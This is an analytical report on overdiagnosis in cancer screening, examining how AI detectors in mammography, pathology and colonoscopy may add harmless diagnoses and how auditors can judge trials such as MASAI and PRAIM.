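In *As you like it*, Njor, Paci and Rebolj tested how much study design affects estimates of overdiagnosis by applying five designs from well-known high estimates to the Funen data. The original studies, from various countries, reported 25–54% overdiagnosis. The same designs gave 21–55% in Funen, although a study that followed the women themselves had found about 1%. Adjusting for the most likely changes in background risk more than halved the high estimates, and excluding women too old to have been screened lowered them further.

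That is strong evidence that the study designs account for most of the disagreement, and following the women themselves is the better way to look for a compensatory drop. But it does not establish that the true figure is 2.3%. The interval around that estimate runs from 3% fewer cancers than expected to 8% more, and by Lynge and colleagues' own conversion, an 8% excess would be more than 20% of screen-detected cancers. The estimate could also miss some overdiagnosis from screening women in their fifties, because only women first invited at about 60 or older had the full follow-up. Jørgensen and colleagues published estimates from 9.9% to 48.3% from a single dataset, depending on whether they included DCIS, which ages they put in the denominator and whether they adjusted for trends in younger women.

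### Two readings of the trials

Researchers from both sides have since reanalysed the randomised trials. Voss and colleagues, including Jørgensen, reviewed 19 trials of screening for five cancers and estimated that 17–38% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, depending on the type of screening. For mammography, they estimated 27% (interval 8% to 45%) after leaving out the trials most likely to give misleading results. For CT screening for lung cancer, the estimate was about 30% (interval 2% to 59%). The 38% estimate is for prostate cancer and comes from all the trials, including those with serious flaws.

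Estimates from single trials ranged from −66% to 67%. A negative estimate would mean that screening prevented cancers, which these tests cannot do, so the negative estimates must come from chance or bias. Voss and colleagues excluded a large American trial of CT screening because its control group had chest X-rays instead of no screening. That trial is almost certainly the source of Grannis's figure of 1% more lung cancers, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

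Voss and colleagues think the true figures are probably higher than their estimates, because many women in the control groups were screened. Njor, Lynge and Rebolj, who all worked on the low Danish estimates, reach the opposite conclusion in a study published in September 2026 in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening less common than previously thought* (2026), they and their colleagues reanalysed all eight mammography trials. They accounted for how many screening rounds each group had, whether the control group was screened, and how long follow-up lasted, then compared the excess in the trials with the excess at the same point in Danish routine screening. The two matched closely. Because they estimate that overdiagnosis in Denmark was below 5%, they concluded that the trials are also consistent with less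 than 5%.

This explains how a trial could show a large excess in its early years without much overdiagnosis. But the match shows only that the trials resemble Denmark. The 5% comes from the Danish estimate, so anyone who thinks Jørgensen and colleagues are right about Denmark has no reason to accept the new figure for the trials.

Healthcare in Europe does not give a denominator for the 5%. If the denominator is the same as for the 2.3%, an excess of 5% would be about 14% of screen-detected cancers, close to Ryser and colleagues' 15.4%.

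The two sides also disagree about the Malmö trial in Sweden, the only one that Voss and colleagues rated at low risk of every kind of bias. Their formula gives an overdiagnosis estimate of 28%. Lynge and colleagues reply that most of the excess came from the oldest women, who had mammograms until about age 76, leaving little time for a compensatory drop. Among women screened only up to 70, the excess was 1%. This is a good reason not to apply the Malmö figure to programmes that stop at 69, but the older women's cancers were still overdiagnosed under the lifetime definition.

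Lynge and colleagues' objection to the Canadian trial is harder to accept. They say that most of the provinces involved introduced routine screening soon afterwards, which left no time for a compensatory drop in diagnoses in the screened group. But if both groups had routine mammograms, the number of diagnoses in the control group should have caught up at the first one. The excess would have lasted only if women from the screened group kept attending more often.

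### A range to work with

Here are the main mammography estimates with their denominators. Three of them come from other sources. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports an English study, led by Oleg Blyuss, of more than 57,000 women. AuntMinnieEurope's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis varies based on study design* gives the figures of the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening, which relied on three trials with long follow-up. *Change in effectiveness of mammography screening with decreasing breast cancer mortality* gives the Norwegian figure.

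| Source | Method | Estimate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blyuss and colleagues, in Allegretto | English screening programme | 3.7% | Screen-detected cancers |
| Lynge and colleagues | Danish women followed past screening age | 6–7% | Screen-detected cancers |
| Ryser and colleagues | Model fitted to US records | 15.4% | Screen-detected cancers |
| Voss and colleagues | Excess in randomised trials | 27% | Screen-detected cancers |
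| UK Panel, in AuntMinnieEurope | Excess in three trials | 11% or 19% | All later cancers, or those diagnosed during the screening years |
| Research Council of Norway | Review of Norwegian screening | 17.5% | Cancers in women invited to screening |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Danish regions before and after screening | About 20% or 33% | All cancers diagnosed at ages 50–69 in screened regions |

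An auditor of a mammography detector could reasonably use 5%, 15% and 30% of screen-detected cancers as low, middle and high values. The low value is close to the English and Danish figures, and the high value is a little above the trial average. An auditor persuaded by Jørgensen and colleagues' preferred calculation would need a high value above 30%. The range is a judgement and applies only to mammography. The trial evidence on lung cancer would justify a much wider range.

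A programme that finds 600 cancers a year by screening would overdiagnose 30 women at the low estimate of 5%, 90 at the middle estimate of 15% and 180 at the high estimate of 30%. These percentages are averages over all the cancers that existing programmes find, so they may not hold for the extra cancers a more sensitive detector would add. The auditor should use all three percentages in every later calculation. If one detector looks better than another at 5% but worse at 30%, the auditor should report this, because the evidence does not yet show which percentage is right.

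## How AI detectors come to overdiagnose, and the choice of reference standard

The estimates so far come from screening in which people read the scans. An AI detector could overdiagnose more than human readers do, even if it performs as its developers intended.

### Training on what pathologists see

Developers usually train a detector on thousands of images, each labelled "cancer" or "not cancer". Training adjusts the detector until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that these labels lead to overdiagnosis. In a Miami Herald op-ed, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they give the example of a system that Google Health and several medical centres trained on tens of thousands of mammograms. Pathologists had decided from biopsies which women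 had cancer, so the system learned the shapes, densities and edges that go with a pathologist's diagnosis.

Pathologists cannot tell Maria's cancer from Helen's, so a detector can learn to predict their diagnoses very well without learning to tell the two cancers apart. Adamson and Welch accept that machine diagnoses will be more consistent than human ones, but warn that "they won't necessarily be closer to the truth" (quoted in Healthcare IT News).

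A well-trained detector's score is roughly the probability that a pathologist would call the lesion cancer, which is the chance of consequential cancer plus the chance of inconsequential cancer. Suppose one patient's scan has a 60% chance of showing a consequential cancer and a 10% chance of showing an inconsequential one, for a score of 70%. A second patient's chances are 15% and 65%, for a score of 80%. The detector ranks the second patient higher, although she is only a quarter as likely to have a consequential cancer, and more training data with the same labels would not fix this.

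The labels are also least reliable for early disease. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight pathologists reviewed 792 skin lesions suspected of being melanoma and agreed unanimously on only 424. They disagreed most about the thinnest invasive melanomas. Researchers at the University of Washington found that specialists in skin pathology diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than other pathologists who reviewed the same biopsies, mainly at the earliest stage. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* (2021) cites a finding that one in four American pathologists give skin lesions a more serious diagnosis because they worry about malpractice claims. A detector trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

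A detector tested against the same kind of label scores higher when it finds harmless disease. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), an AI system and a group of 11 pathologists read 150 prostate biopsy slides, 109 of which showed cancer according to two other experts. The AI flagged all 109 (100% sensitivity), and the pathologists' consensus flagged 107 (98.2%). The two slides the pathologists missed contained small areas of low-grade cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, and nobody knows whether finding it would have helped either patient.

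### Smaller lesions and more people

A more sensitive detector finds smaller lesions, which are more often inconsequential, partly because the lead time is longer. Adamson and Welch add that subtler findings on a scan lead to more biopsies, so pathologists must judge subtler abnormalities in the tissue.

Breast screening provides some evidence of this. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the extra cancers found by AI were mostly of a slow-growing type, while the cancers it missed included four of an aggressive type that radiologists had caught. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (2026) similarly warns that some of the lesions AI finds on prostate scans and radiologists miss may be clinically insignificant. The history of the PSA blood test shows that finding more prostate cancer doesn't necessarily save lives.

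An auditor who looks only at the overall share of cancers that are overdiagnosed can easily miss the overdiagnosis an AI detector adds. Suppose a programme finds 600 cancers a year, of which 90, or 15%, are overdiagnosed. It adds an AI detector, which finds another 60 cancers, 24 of them overdiagnosed. The overall share rises only to 114 out of 660, or about 17%, even though 40% of the cancers found because of the AI are overdiagnosed.

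AI can also increase overdiagnosis by making scans and slides cheaper to read. Adamson and Welch expect laboratories to examine more tissue from more patients, and Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, notes that doctors may order more tests. Cheap thyroid scans increased overdiagnosis in South Korea.

Overdiagnosis can increase even if the detector's accuracy doesn't change. The detector in the earlier six-cell example overdiagnosed 18 out of 10,000 people. If a hospital uses it to screen 20,000 similar people instead, it will overdiagnose 36, while its false-negative rate, false-positive rate and positive predictive value stay the same. It will also find twice as many dangerous cancers, so screening more people may be worthwhile. But if the extra people are at low risk, or too old to benefit, the balance of benefit and harm will be worse. An auditor should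 ask who will be scanned and how often, as well as how accurately the detector reads each scan.

### Risk scores sold to the public

Some AI tools estimate a person's risk of future disease instead of looking for existing disease. Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the family doctor Kenny Lin on a test that American regulators approved in 2025. The software analyses one recent mammogram and classifies a woman's five-year risk of developing breast cancer as average (below 1.7%), intermediate (1.7% to 3%) or high (above 3%). The company Everlywell sells the test for $249 without a doctor's order. It tells customers to discuss the report with their own doctor, who may suggest more intensive screening or preventive drugs for women at intermediate or high risk.

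The score causes overdiagnosis indirectly, because women with high scores get more scans. A woman just over the threshold for high risk has only about a 3% chance of developing breast cancer in the next five years. Lin points out that nobody knows whether more accurate risk prediction improves patients' health. In earlier trials, preventive drugs reduced breast cancer diagnoses but not deaths from the disease.

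These tools can also appear more accurate than they are. Women with high scores have more scans, which find more cancers, including harmless ones, and the extra diagnoses then seem to confirm the scores. The problem is worse if the tool treats all breast cancers as the same outcome. In *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, Badal, Lee and Esserman (2023) note that some tools do not distinguish DCIS from invasive cancer, and say this will maintain or even worsen overdiagnosis.

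Companies also sell full-body scans and blood tests for many cancers directly to the public. The physician Sumant Ranji warns that any abnormal result will lead to further imaging or invasive tests, which hospitals may not have the staff to perform.

### Small polyps in colonoscopy

The best randomised evidence outside breast cancer comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can slowly turn into cancer, though most never do. AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which the doctor then usually removes. If the growth was an adenoma that would never have caused harm, the patient gains nothing from its removal and may need repeat colonoscopies, known as surveillance.

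*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, sets out the evidence for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The first four rows below come from a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, and the last three from a simulation of people in their sixties over ten years. Advanced adenomas are large or look more abnormal under the microscope.

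| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma or similar polyp | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Bowel cancers per 10,000 patients | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer per 10,000 patients | 15 | 13 |
| Patients needing surveillance per 10,000 | 2,645 | 3,280 |

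Nearly one in five of the adenomas that doctors found without AI were advanced, compared with about one in twenty of the extra adenomas found with AI. The second figure is rough because the small increase in advanced adenomas could have been due to chance, but most of the extra adenomas were clearly not advanced.

In the simulation, 635 more people per 10,000 needed surveillance and 11 fewer developed cancer, or about 58 extra people under surveillance for each cancer prevented. The estimate of 11 is very uncertain, with an interval from 35 fewer cancers to 17 more. It also rests on observational data showing that patients of doctors who find more adenomas later develop fewer cancers. If AI mainly finds extra tiny adenomas, whereas better doctors also find more of the dangerous ones, the simulation overstates the benefit. But small adenomas may take more than ten years to become cancer, so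 the simulation could also have missed some of the benefit.

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors were already good at finding adenomas. The number of adenomas of 5 millimetres or less found per colonoscopy rose from 0.75 without computer assistance to 0.91 with it, while the number of advanced adenomas barely changed (0.24 and 0.26). Doctors removed almost no extra polyps of the kinds that do not lead to cancer, so an auditor counting false alarms would have found nothing wrong.

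Under American guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the AI group were due back in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the other patients. Under European guidelines, which have a three-year category, the shares were almost equal. The harm from finding an extra adenoma therefore depends partly on the follow-up rules. These may become less strict, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Hoch-Risiko-Adenome* (2026) reports a randomised trial suggesting that even patients with high-risk adenomas could wait five years instead of three.

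Guideline panels reached three different conclusions in 2025 about computer-aided detection in colonoscopy. An international panel convened for the BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The European panel used the same evidence and made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. The BMJ and European panels largely agreed on the facts, but the BMJ panel thought most well-informed patients would rather avoid extra surveillance than take a small and uncertain chance of preventing cancer, while most of the European panel thought the opposite.

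The 44 trials show that AI helps doctors find adenomas, and the cardiologist Eric Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, cites them as evidence of a substantial advantage that has yet to become part of standard practice. But Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed 52 studies of eight systems and found no data on later bowel cancers or deaths. Until there are such data, the BMJ panel's caution seems reasonable for doctors who already find most adenomas. The case for AI is stronger for less skilled doctors who miss many, because the ones they miss are more likely to include large adenomas.

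### Choosing the reference standard

An auditor has to decide what counts as disease before measuring anything. Suppose two detectors read the same scans from 100 people with cancer, 60 of whom have high-grade disease. Detector A flags 90 of the cancers, including 54 high-grade ones. Detector B flags 84, including 58 high-grade ones. A is more sensitive for cancer overall (90% against 84%), but B is more sensitive for high-grade cancer (97% against 90%). Similarly, in the colonoscopy trials, AI found adenomas in eight more patients per 100, but advanced adenomas in only about one more.

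The main options are these:

| Reference standard | What it records | Cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathologist's report | Whether the tissue looked like cancer to one expert | Almost none, since the report exists | Days or weeks |
| Panel, with disagreement kept | How far experts agree about the tissue | Several experts read every slide | Weeks or months |
| Severity cut-off | Whether the disease has features linked to harm | Low, if reports already give the grade | Days or weeks |
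| Later outcomes | What happened to the patient | Long follow-up and linked records | Years, often decades |

A single pathologist's report is enough to check whether a detector finds cancer, but not whether it overdiagnoses, because Maria and Helen get the same label.

Adamson and Welch propose having a diverse panel sort cases into three categories: unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, and disputed. Doctors could then investigate less invasive treatment for patients with disputed cases. This keeps information about disagreement that a majority vote would discard, but it is expensive. Eight pathologists each reading 792 lesions would have to do more than 6,000 readings. *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* (University of Surrey, 2026) quotes researchers who describe having every expert review every training case as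 costly and slow.

The size of the middle category also depends on the size of the panel. If each pathologist independently has a 90% chance of calling a particular lesion cancer, a panel of three will be unanimous about 73% of the time and a panel of eight only 43%. More importantly, experts can all agree that a lesion is cancer even when it is harmless. Many of the tiny thyroid cancers found in the Finnish autopsies would probably have been easy for a panel to recognise. Adamson and Welch think patients whose pathologists disagree should be more optimistic about their prognosis, which is plausible but would need checking against those patients' outcomes.

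A severity cut-off, such as counting only high-grade prostate cancers, invasive breast cancers or advanced adenomas, comes closer to what patients care about. The main danger is that it excludes disease that would have caused harm. Hofmann's figure suggests that about 18% of localised, low-grade prostate cancers eventually cause harm, and a detector could miss all of those and still get a perfect score. The cut-off also fails to distinguish Maria from Helen, whose tumours had the same grade, and it ignores age, although a high-grade cancer in a frail 85-year-old may well be an overdiagnosis. Finally, it depends on uncertain grading. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* notes that AI grading of prostate cancer varies most in the borderline cases that matter most for treatment.

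Overdiagnosis depends on what would have happened to the patient without treatment, but almost everyone diagnosed with cancer gets treated, so later outcomes can mislead an auditor. Suppose 80 out of 100 cancers would have killed the patient if left alone, and treatment saves 60 of those patients. An auditor who uses death from cancer as the standard will record 20 dangerous cancers and 80 harmless ones, even though 60 of the "harmless" ones would have been deadly without treatment. A detector trained on those labels would learn to give low scores to the cancers that doctors can cure.

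Patients under active surveillance provide more evidence, because their disease goes untreated for a while. But doctors choose them because they seem to be at low risk, and many are treated later, so their results may not apply to other patients. Auditors can also use cancers found through symptoms after a negative screen. These cancers were not overdiagnosed, since they caused symptoms, and the auditor can run the detector on the earlier scan to see whether it would have flagged them. This helps measure how much dangerous disease the detector misses, but not how many of the cancers it flags are harmless. Some of the cancers may also have been too small to see on the earlier scan, or may not have existed yet.

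For most audits, a severity cut-off is the best main standard, because it is affordable and separates at least some of the disease that matters from some that doesn't. The auditor should choose the cut-off before seeing any results, and also report the figures for all cancers. If the two standards favour different detectors, as with A and B, the auditor should examine the extra low-grade cancers more closely, perhaps with a panel. Outcome data from the following years can then show whether the cut-off was in the right place.

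### Predicting which disease will progress

AI might also reduce overdiagnosis by helping doctors with prognosis, as Pedersen and colleagues argue. Badal and colleagues want developers to predict the risk of each subtype of breast cancer, so that doctors can match treatment to the likely severity. If a detector could identify Helen's cancer as harmless, greater sensitivity would do much less damage.

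Karolinska Institutet's *AI sharpens pathologists' interpretation of tissue samples* (2025) describes some progress on prognosis. Pathologists examined melanoma samples for immune cells in and around the tumour, which are a clue to how the patient will do. When they used an AI tool, their assessments were more consistent and described patients' prognoses more accurately. Because these patients had already been diagnosed with melanoma, better prognosis could spare some of them unnecessary treatment, but preventing overdiagnosis would require a prediction early enough for doctors to leave the lesion alone.

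In colonoscopy, some systems try to classify a polyp before the doctor removes it. Downes and colleagues found nine studies of such systems, with inconsistent results. Even an accurate system would not solve the problem of overdiagnosis, because it would judge whether a polyp belongs to a type that can become cancer, not whether that particular polyp will.

Prediction would also have to be very accurate. Suppose 15 of 100 cancers found by screening are harmless, and an AI tool correctly labels 12 of them as harmless. If it also gives that label to 5% of the other 85, about four of the 16 cancers labelled harmless, or a quarter, would be dangerous. That error rate is too high to send these patients home without follow-up, though it might be acceptable if doctors monitored all 16 and treated those whose cancers grew.

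Progress may require better data on patient outcomes as well as better algorithms. Pedersen and colleagues observed in 2020 that medical AI studies lacked good outcome data more often than they lacked good algorithms. This shortage is especially hard to fix for overdiagnosis, because a developer would need to know what happened to many patients whose cancers doctors found but did not treat.

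## Judging a trial of AI screening for overdiagnosis

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, and its analysis covers 105,915 Swedish women. Its results are very good by the usual measures, but they do not show how many of the extra cancers were harmless. The published counts are detailed enough for an auditor to work out why this remains unknown.

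### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, women aged 40 to 80 had routine mammograms at four sites in southwest Sweden. A computer then randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two reading methods. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the AI arm, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

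In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the mammogram without them. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The results therefore apply to radiologists working with AI, and the software alone might have done much worse or better.

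Because the assignment was random, the two arms should have contained nearly the same number of cancers, both harmful and harmless. But women in both arms had mammograms, so the trial can measure only the overdiagnosis that AI adds to ordinary screening. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can use the trial to compare ethnic groups.

The main outcome of the MASAI trial was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers set the limit at 20% more interval cancers than in the control arm. An equal rate would have counted as a success, because radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings.

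### Counting the cancers in both arms

The screening figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The interval cancer figures come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

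| | AI arm (53,043 women) | Control arm (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Known cancers in total | 420 | 355 |

The false-positive rates were almost identical, with a ratio of 1.01. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI arm, and 76 of those extra recalls ended in a cancer diagnosis. An auditor who checked only for false positives would conclude that nearly all the extra recalls were justified.

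Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control arm (93). The ratio is 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under the limit of 1.20, so the AI arm passed the test. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as saying the study "was not powered to show superiority". But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the years after screening without mentioning that chance could explain it.

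The AI arm therefore had 76 more cancers at screening and 11 fewer afterwards, a surplus of 65. Some of these may be cancers that would have been diagnosed later in the control arm, some may be overdiagnosed, and some may be due to chance. If the two reading methods led to the same number of diagnoses, a gap this large would appear only about one time in 50, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole surplus. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 120.

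Two years is too short to separate early detection from overdiagnosis. Suppose that progressive cancers stay silent for 6.6 years on average, as Ryser and colleagues estimated, and cause symptoms at a constant rate. Only about 26% of those found early would then have caused symptoms within two years. The AI arm should therefore have had about 20 fewer interval cancers if none of the 76 extra cancers were harmless, and about 14 fewer if 30% were. It had 11 fewer, but the published interval runs from about 33 fewer to 17 more. That range is consistent with both assumptions, and even with all 76 being harmless, which would mean no reduction.

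An auditor can still calculate a range. If the extra cancers were harmless as often as other screen-detected cancers, AI caused 4 more women to be overdiagnosed at the low value of 5%, 11 at the middle value of 15% and 23 at the high value of 30%. If the whole surplus was harmless, the figure is 65, or about 1.2 per 1,000 women screened.

### How overdiagnosis raises sensitivity

Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity in the AI arm, at 80.5% (338 of 420) against 73.8% (262 of 355). They calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by all known cancers.

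Missing harmless cancers barely changes this figure, because a cancer that nobody finds is counted in neither number. Finding harmless cancers raises the figure, as in the earlier six-cell example.

The trial's own figures can demonstrate the size of this effect. Take the control arm and add 76 harmless cancers at screening, changing nothing else. For comparison, take the control arm again and suppose instead that radiologists had caught 11 of its interval cancers at screening:

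| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm, as observed | 262 | 93 | 73.8% | 25.5% |
| Control arm plus 76 harmless cancers | 338 | 93 | 78.4% | 30.6% |
| Control arm with 11 interval cancers caught early | 273 | 82 | 76.9% | 26.3% |
| AI arm, as observed | 338 | 82 | 80.5% | 30.5% |

Detecting the 76 harmless cancers helps nobody, but it closes more than two-thirds of the gap in sensitivity between the two arms. It also raises the positive predictive value of a recall to the AI arm's level and leaves the false-positive rate unchanged. Catching 11 interval cancers early raises sensitivity by less, even though it could save lives.

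This is a demonstration, not an estimate. It doesn't mean that the 76 extra cancers in MASAI were harmless, and there is good evidence that many of them were not harmless.

### Which cancers made up the surplus

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. Most of these 53 measured 11 to 20 millimetres, so the extra invasive cancers found with AI were not mainly the tiniest tumours. Of the 53, 21 belonged to subtypes other than luminal A, the slowest-growing common type. These subtypes included triple-negative cancers, which lack the three main targets for breast cancer drugs and tend to be aggressive. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers in the AI arm and 6 in the control arm.

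The other 23 were in situ cancers, whose number rose from 45 to 68. Nearly all of them were DCIS, and 12 of the extra cases were high-grade DCIS, the grade most likely to become invasive. The number of lowest-grade cases did not rise.

Hernström and colleagues conclude from this pattern that AI probably helps to detect "clinically relevant" cancer early. They accept that the nine extra cases of intermediate-grade DCIS could add to overdiagnosis, but consider the number small. Lång and colleagues were more worried in the trial's first report, which covered 80,000 women. The AI arm had 60 in situ cancers and the control arm had 38, which they said "could be concerning in terms of overdiagnosis". They suggested that the software might be oversensitive to calcifications, the specks of calcium that often reveal DCIS on a mammogram.

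The finding on lowest-grade DCIS is weaker than it sounds, because each arm had only three such cases. Low-grade invasive cancers are more informative. They rose from 67 to 100, accounting for 33 of the 76 extra cancers, and were the only invasive grade whose increase was clearly larger than chance would produce. Hernström and colleagues consider only DCIS when they discuss overdiagnosis in their results, but doctors can overdiagnose low-grade invasive cancers too.

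The table below combines the counts from both reports, including interval cancers. Some figures come from subtraction, and interval cancers not listed as invasive are assumed to have been in situ.

| Type of cancer | At screening, AI and control | Interval, AI and control | Total, AI and control | Surplus in AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, not luminal A | 98 and 77 | 43 and 59 | 141 and 136 | 5 |
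| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 and 140 | 32 and 30 | 204 and 170 | 34 |
| In situ | 68 and 45 | 7 and 4 | 75 and 49 | 26 |
| All | 338 and 262 | 82 and 93 | 420 and 355 | 65 |

In the first row, the AI arm had 21 more of the faster-growing cancers at screening and 16 fewer afterwards. The two arms' totals almost match, as they should if AI found the same cancers sooner. Because these cancers are the most likely to kill, this is the trial's best evidence that AI-supported screening does some good. But the numbers are small, and the drop in interval cancers could be due to chance.

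Almost all of the surplus is in the other two rows. The AI arm had 55 more slow-growing or in situ cancers at screening, and no fewer afterwards. Overdiagnosis would produce this result, but so would early detection of cancers that take five or ten years to cause symptoms, because such cancers in the control arm would not yet have caused symptoms after two years.

The table also helps to explain why Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for in situ cancer. Sensitivity for in situ cancer was just over 90% in both arms (68 of 75 and 45 of 49). In situ cancer rarely causes symptoms, so few cases are found between screens, even if radiologists miss many. An auditor can therefore learn very little from high sensitivity for in situ cancer.

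Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasiveness is some evidence against overdiagnosis, but small size and clear lymph nodes are not, because one would expect them in an overdiagnosed cancer too. Some commentators have read more into these findings than the data can support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, for example, describes them as "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

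Tumours over 20 millimetres are better evidence. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should grow this large. The AI arm had 82 (44 found at screening and 38 between screens), 14 fewer than the control arm's 96 (48 and 48). Chance could easily explain this difference, but if it widens with longer follow-up, it will be hard to explain as overdiagnosis.

Gommers and colleagues call the outcomes "consistently favourable" and say that screening programmes may consider adopting the method. That is a reasonable conclusion for a programme short of radiologists, since the AI arm did at least as well on interval cancers with far fewer readings. But it does not establish whether the extra diagnoses are worth having. Lång told ecancer that studies of later screening rounds would be needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving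 more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial but listed the lack of long-term outcomes among its limitations.

### Evidence from Germany, Denmark and Britain

The German PRAIM study gives more reason for concern about DCIS. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. The AI system, Vara MG, labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist dismissed a mammogram that the system rated highly suspicious, the system showed an alert prompting a second look.

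In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. DCIS therefore made up about 60% of the extra cancers in PRAIM, while in situ cancers made up 30% in MASAI. Recalls fell slightly, and biopsies were more likely to find cancer.

PRAIM was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it mainly for mammograms the software had already labelled normal, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and their checks found no remaining bias in the overall detection rate. However, radiologists using AI found fewer high-grade invasive cancers, 0.6 per 1,000 against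 0.8. Better detection should not lower that rate in a single round of screening, so the radiologists may have missed some of these cancers, the groups may have differed, or the difference may be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues say the increase in DCIS raises concerns about overdiagnosis, though they think some of these cases would otherwise have become invasive cancers. They still call for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines. The software showed its alert for 2,233 mammograms, and radiologists rejected it for 1,156 of them. Eisemann and colleagues propose following those women, which would be useful because it would give some idea of how many suspicious areas turn into cancer when doctors leave them alone. The radiologists presumably rejected alerts for the least worrying areas, so the result would probably understate the danger of the rest.

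The Danish evidence comes from comparing screening in the Capital Region before and after it introduced AI in November 2021. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. DCIS made up a larger share of the cancers after the change. Wang and colleagues report that the share of tumours no larger than one centimetre rose from 36.6% to 44.9%.

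Andreas Lauritzen, who led the Danish study, said that the smaller tumours could indicate earlier detection. They could also indicate overdiagnosis, and follow-up lasted only 180 days. The study had no control group, so other changes in Danish screening at the time could have affected the figures. In an accompanying editorial, two American radiologists cautioned that the higher detection rate might not mean fewer interval cancers or better outcomes for patients. An auditor who used "overdiagnosis" to mean the false-positive rate would report that it had fallen by about a third in Denmark, even though true overdiagnosis may have risen.

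Two British studies tested Google's AI system on stored mammograms from the National Health Service. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used scans from 115,973 women, with records of any cancer diagnosed in the next 39 months. The AI flagged 25% of the 336 cancers that later appeared between screens. This is good evidence that it can find dangerous disease, although it marked the exact spot in only 58% of those cases. It also flagged 25% of the 789 cancers found at the next screen three years later. Some of these may already have been overdiagnosed, in which case finding them three years sooner would not have helped the patients.

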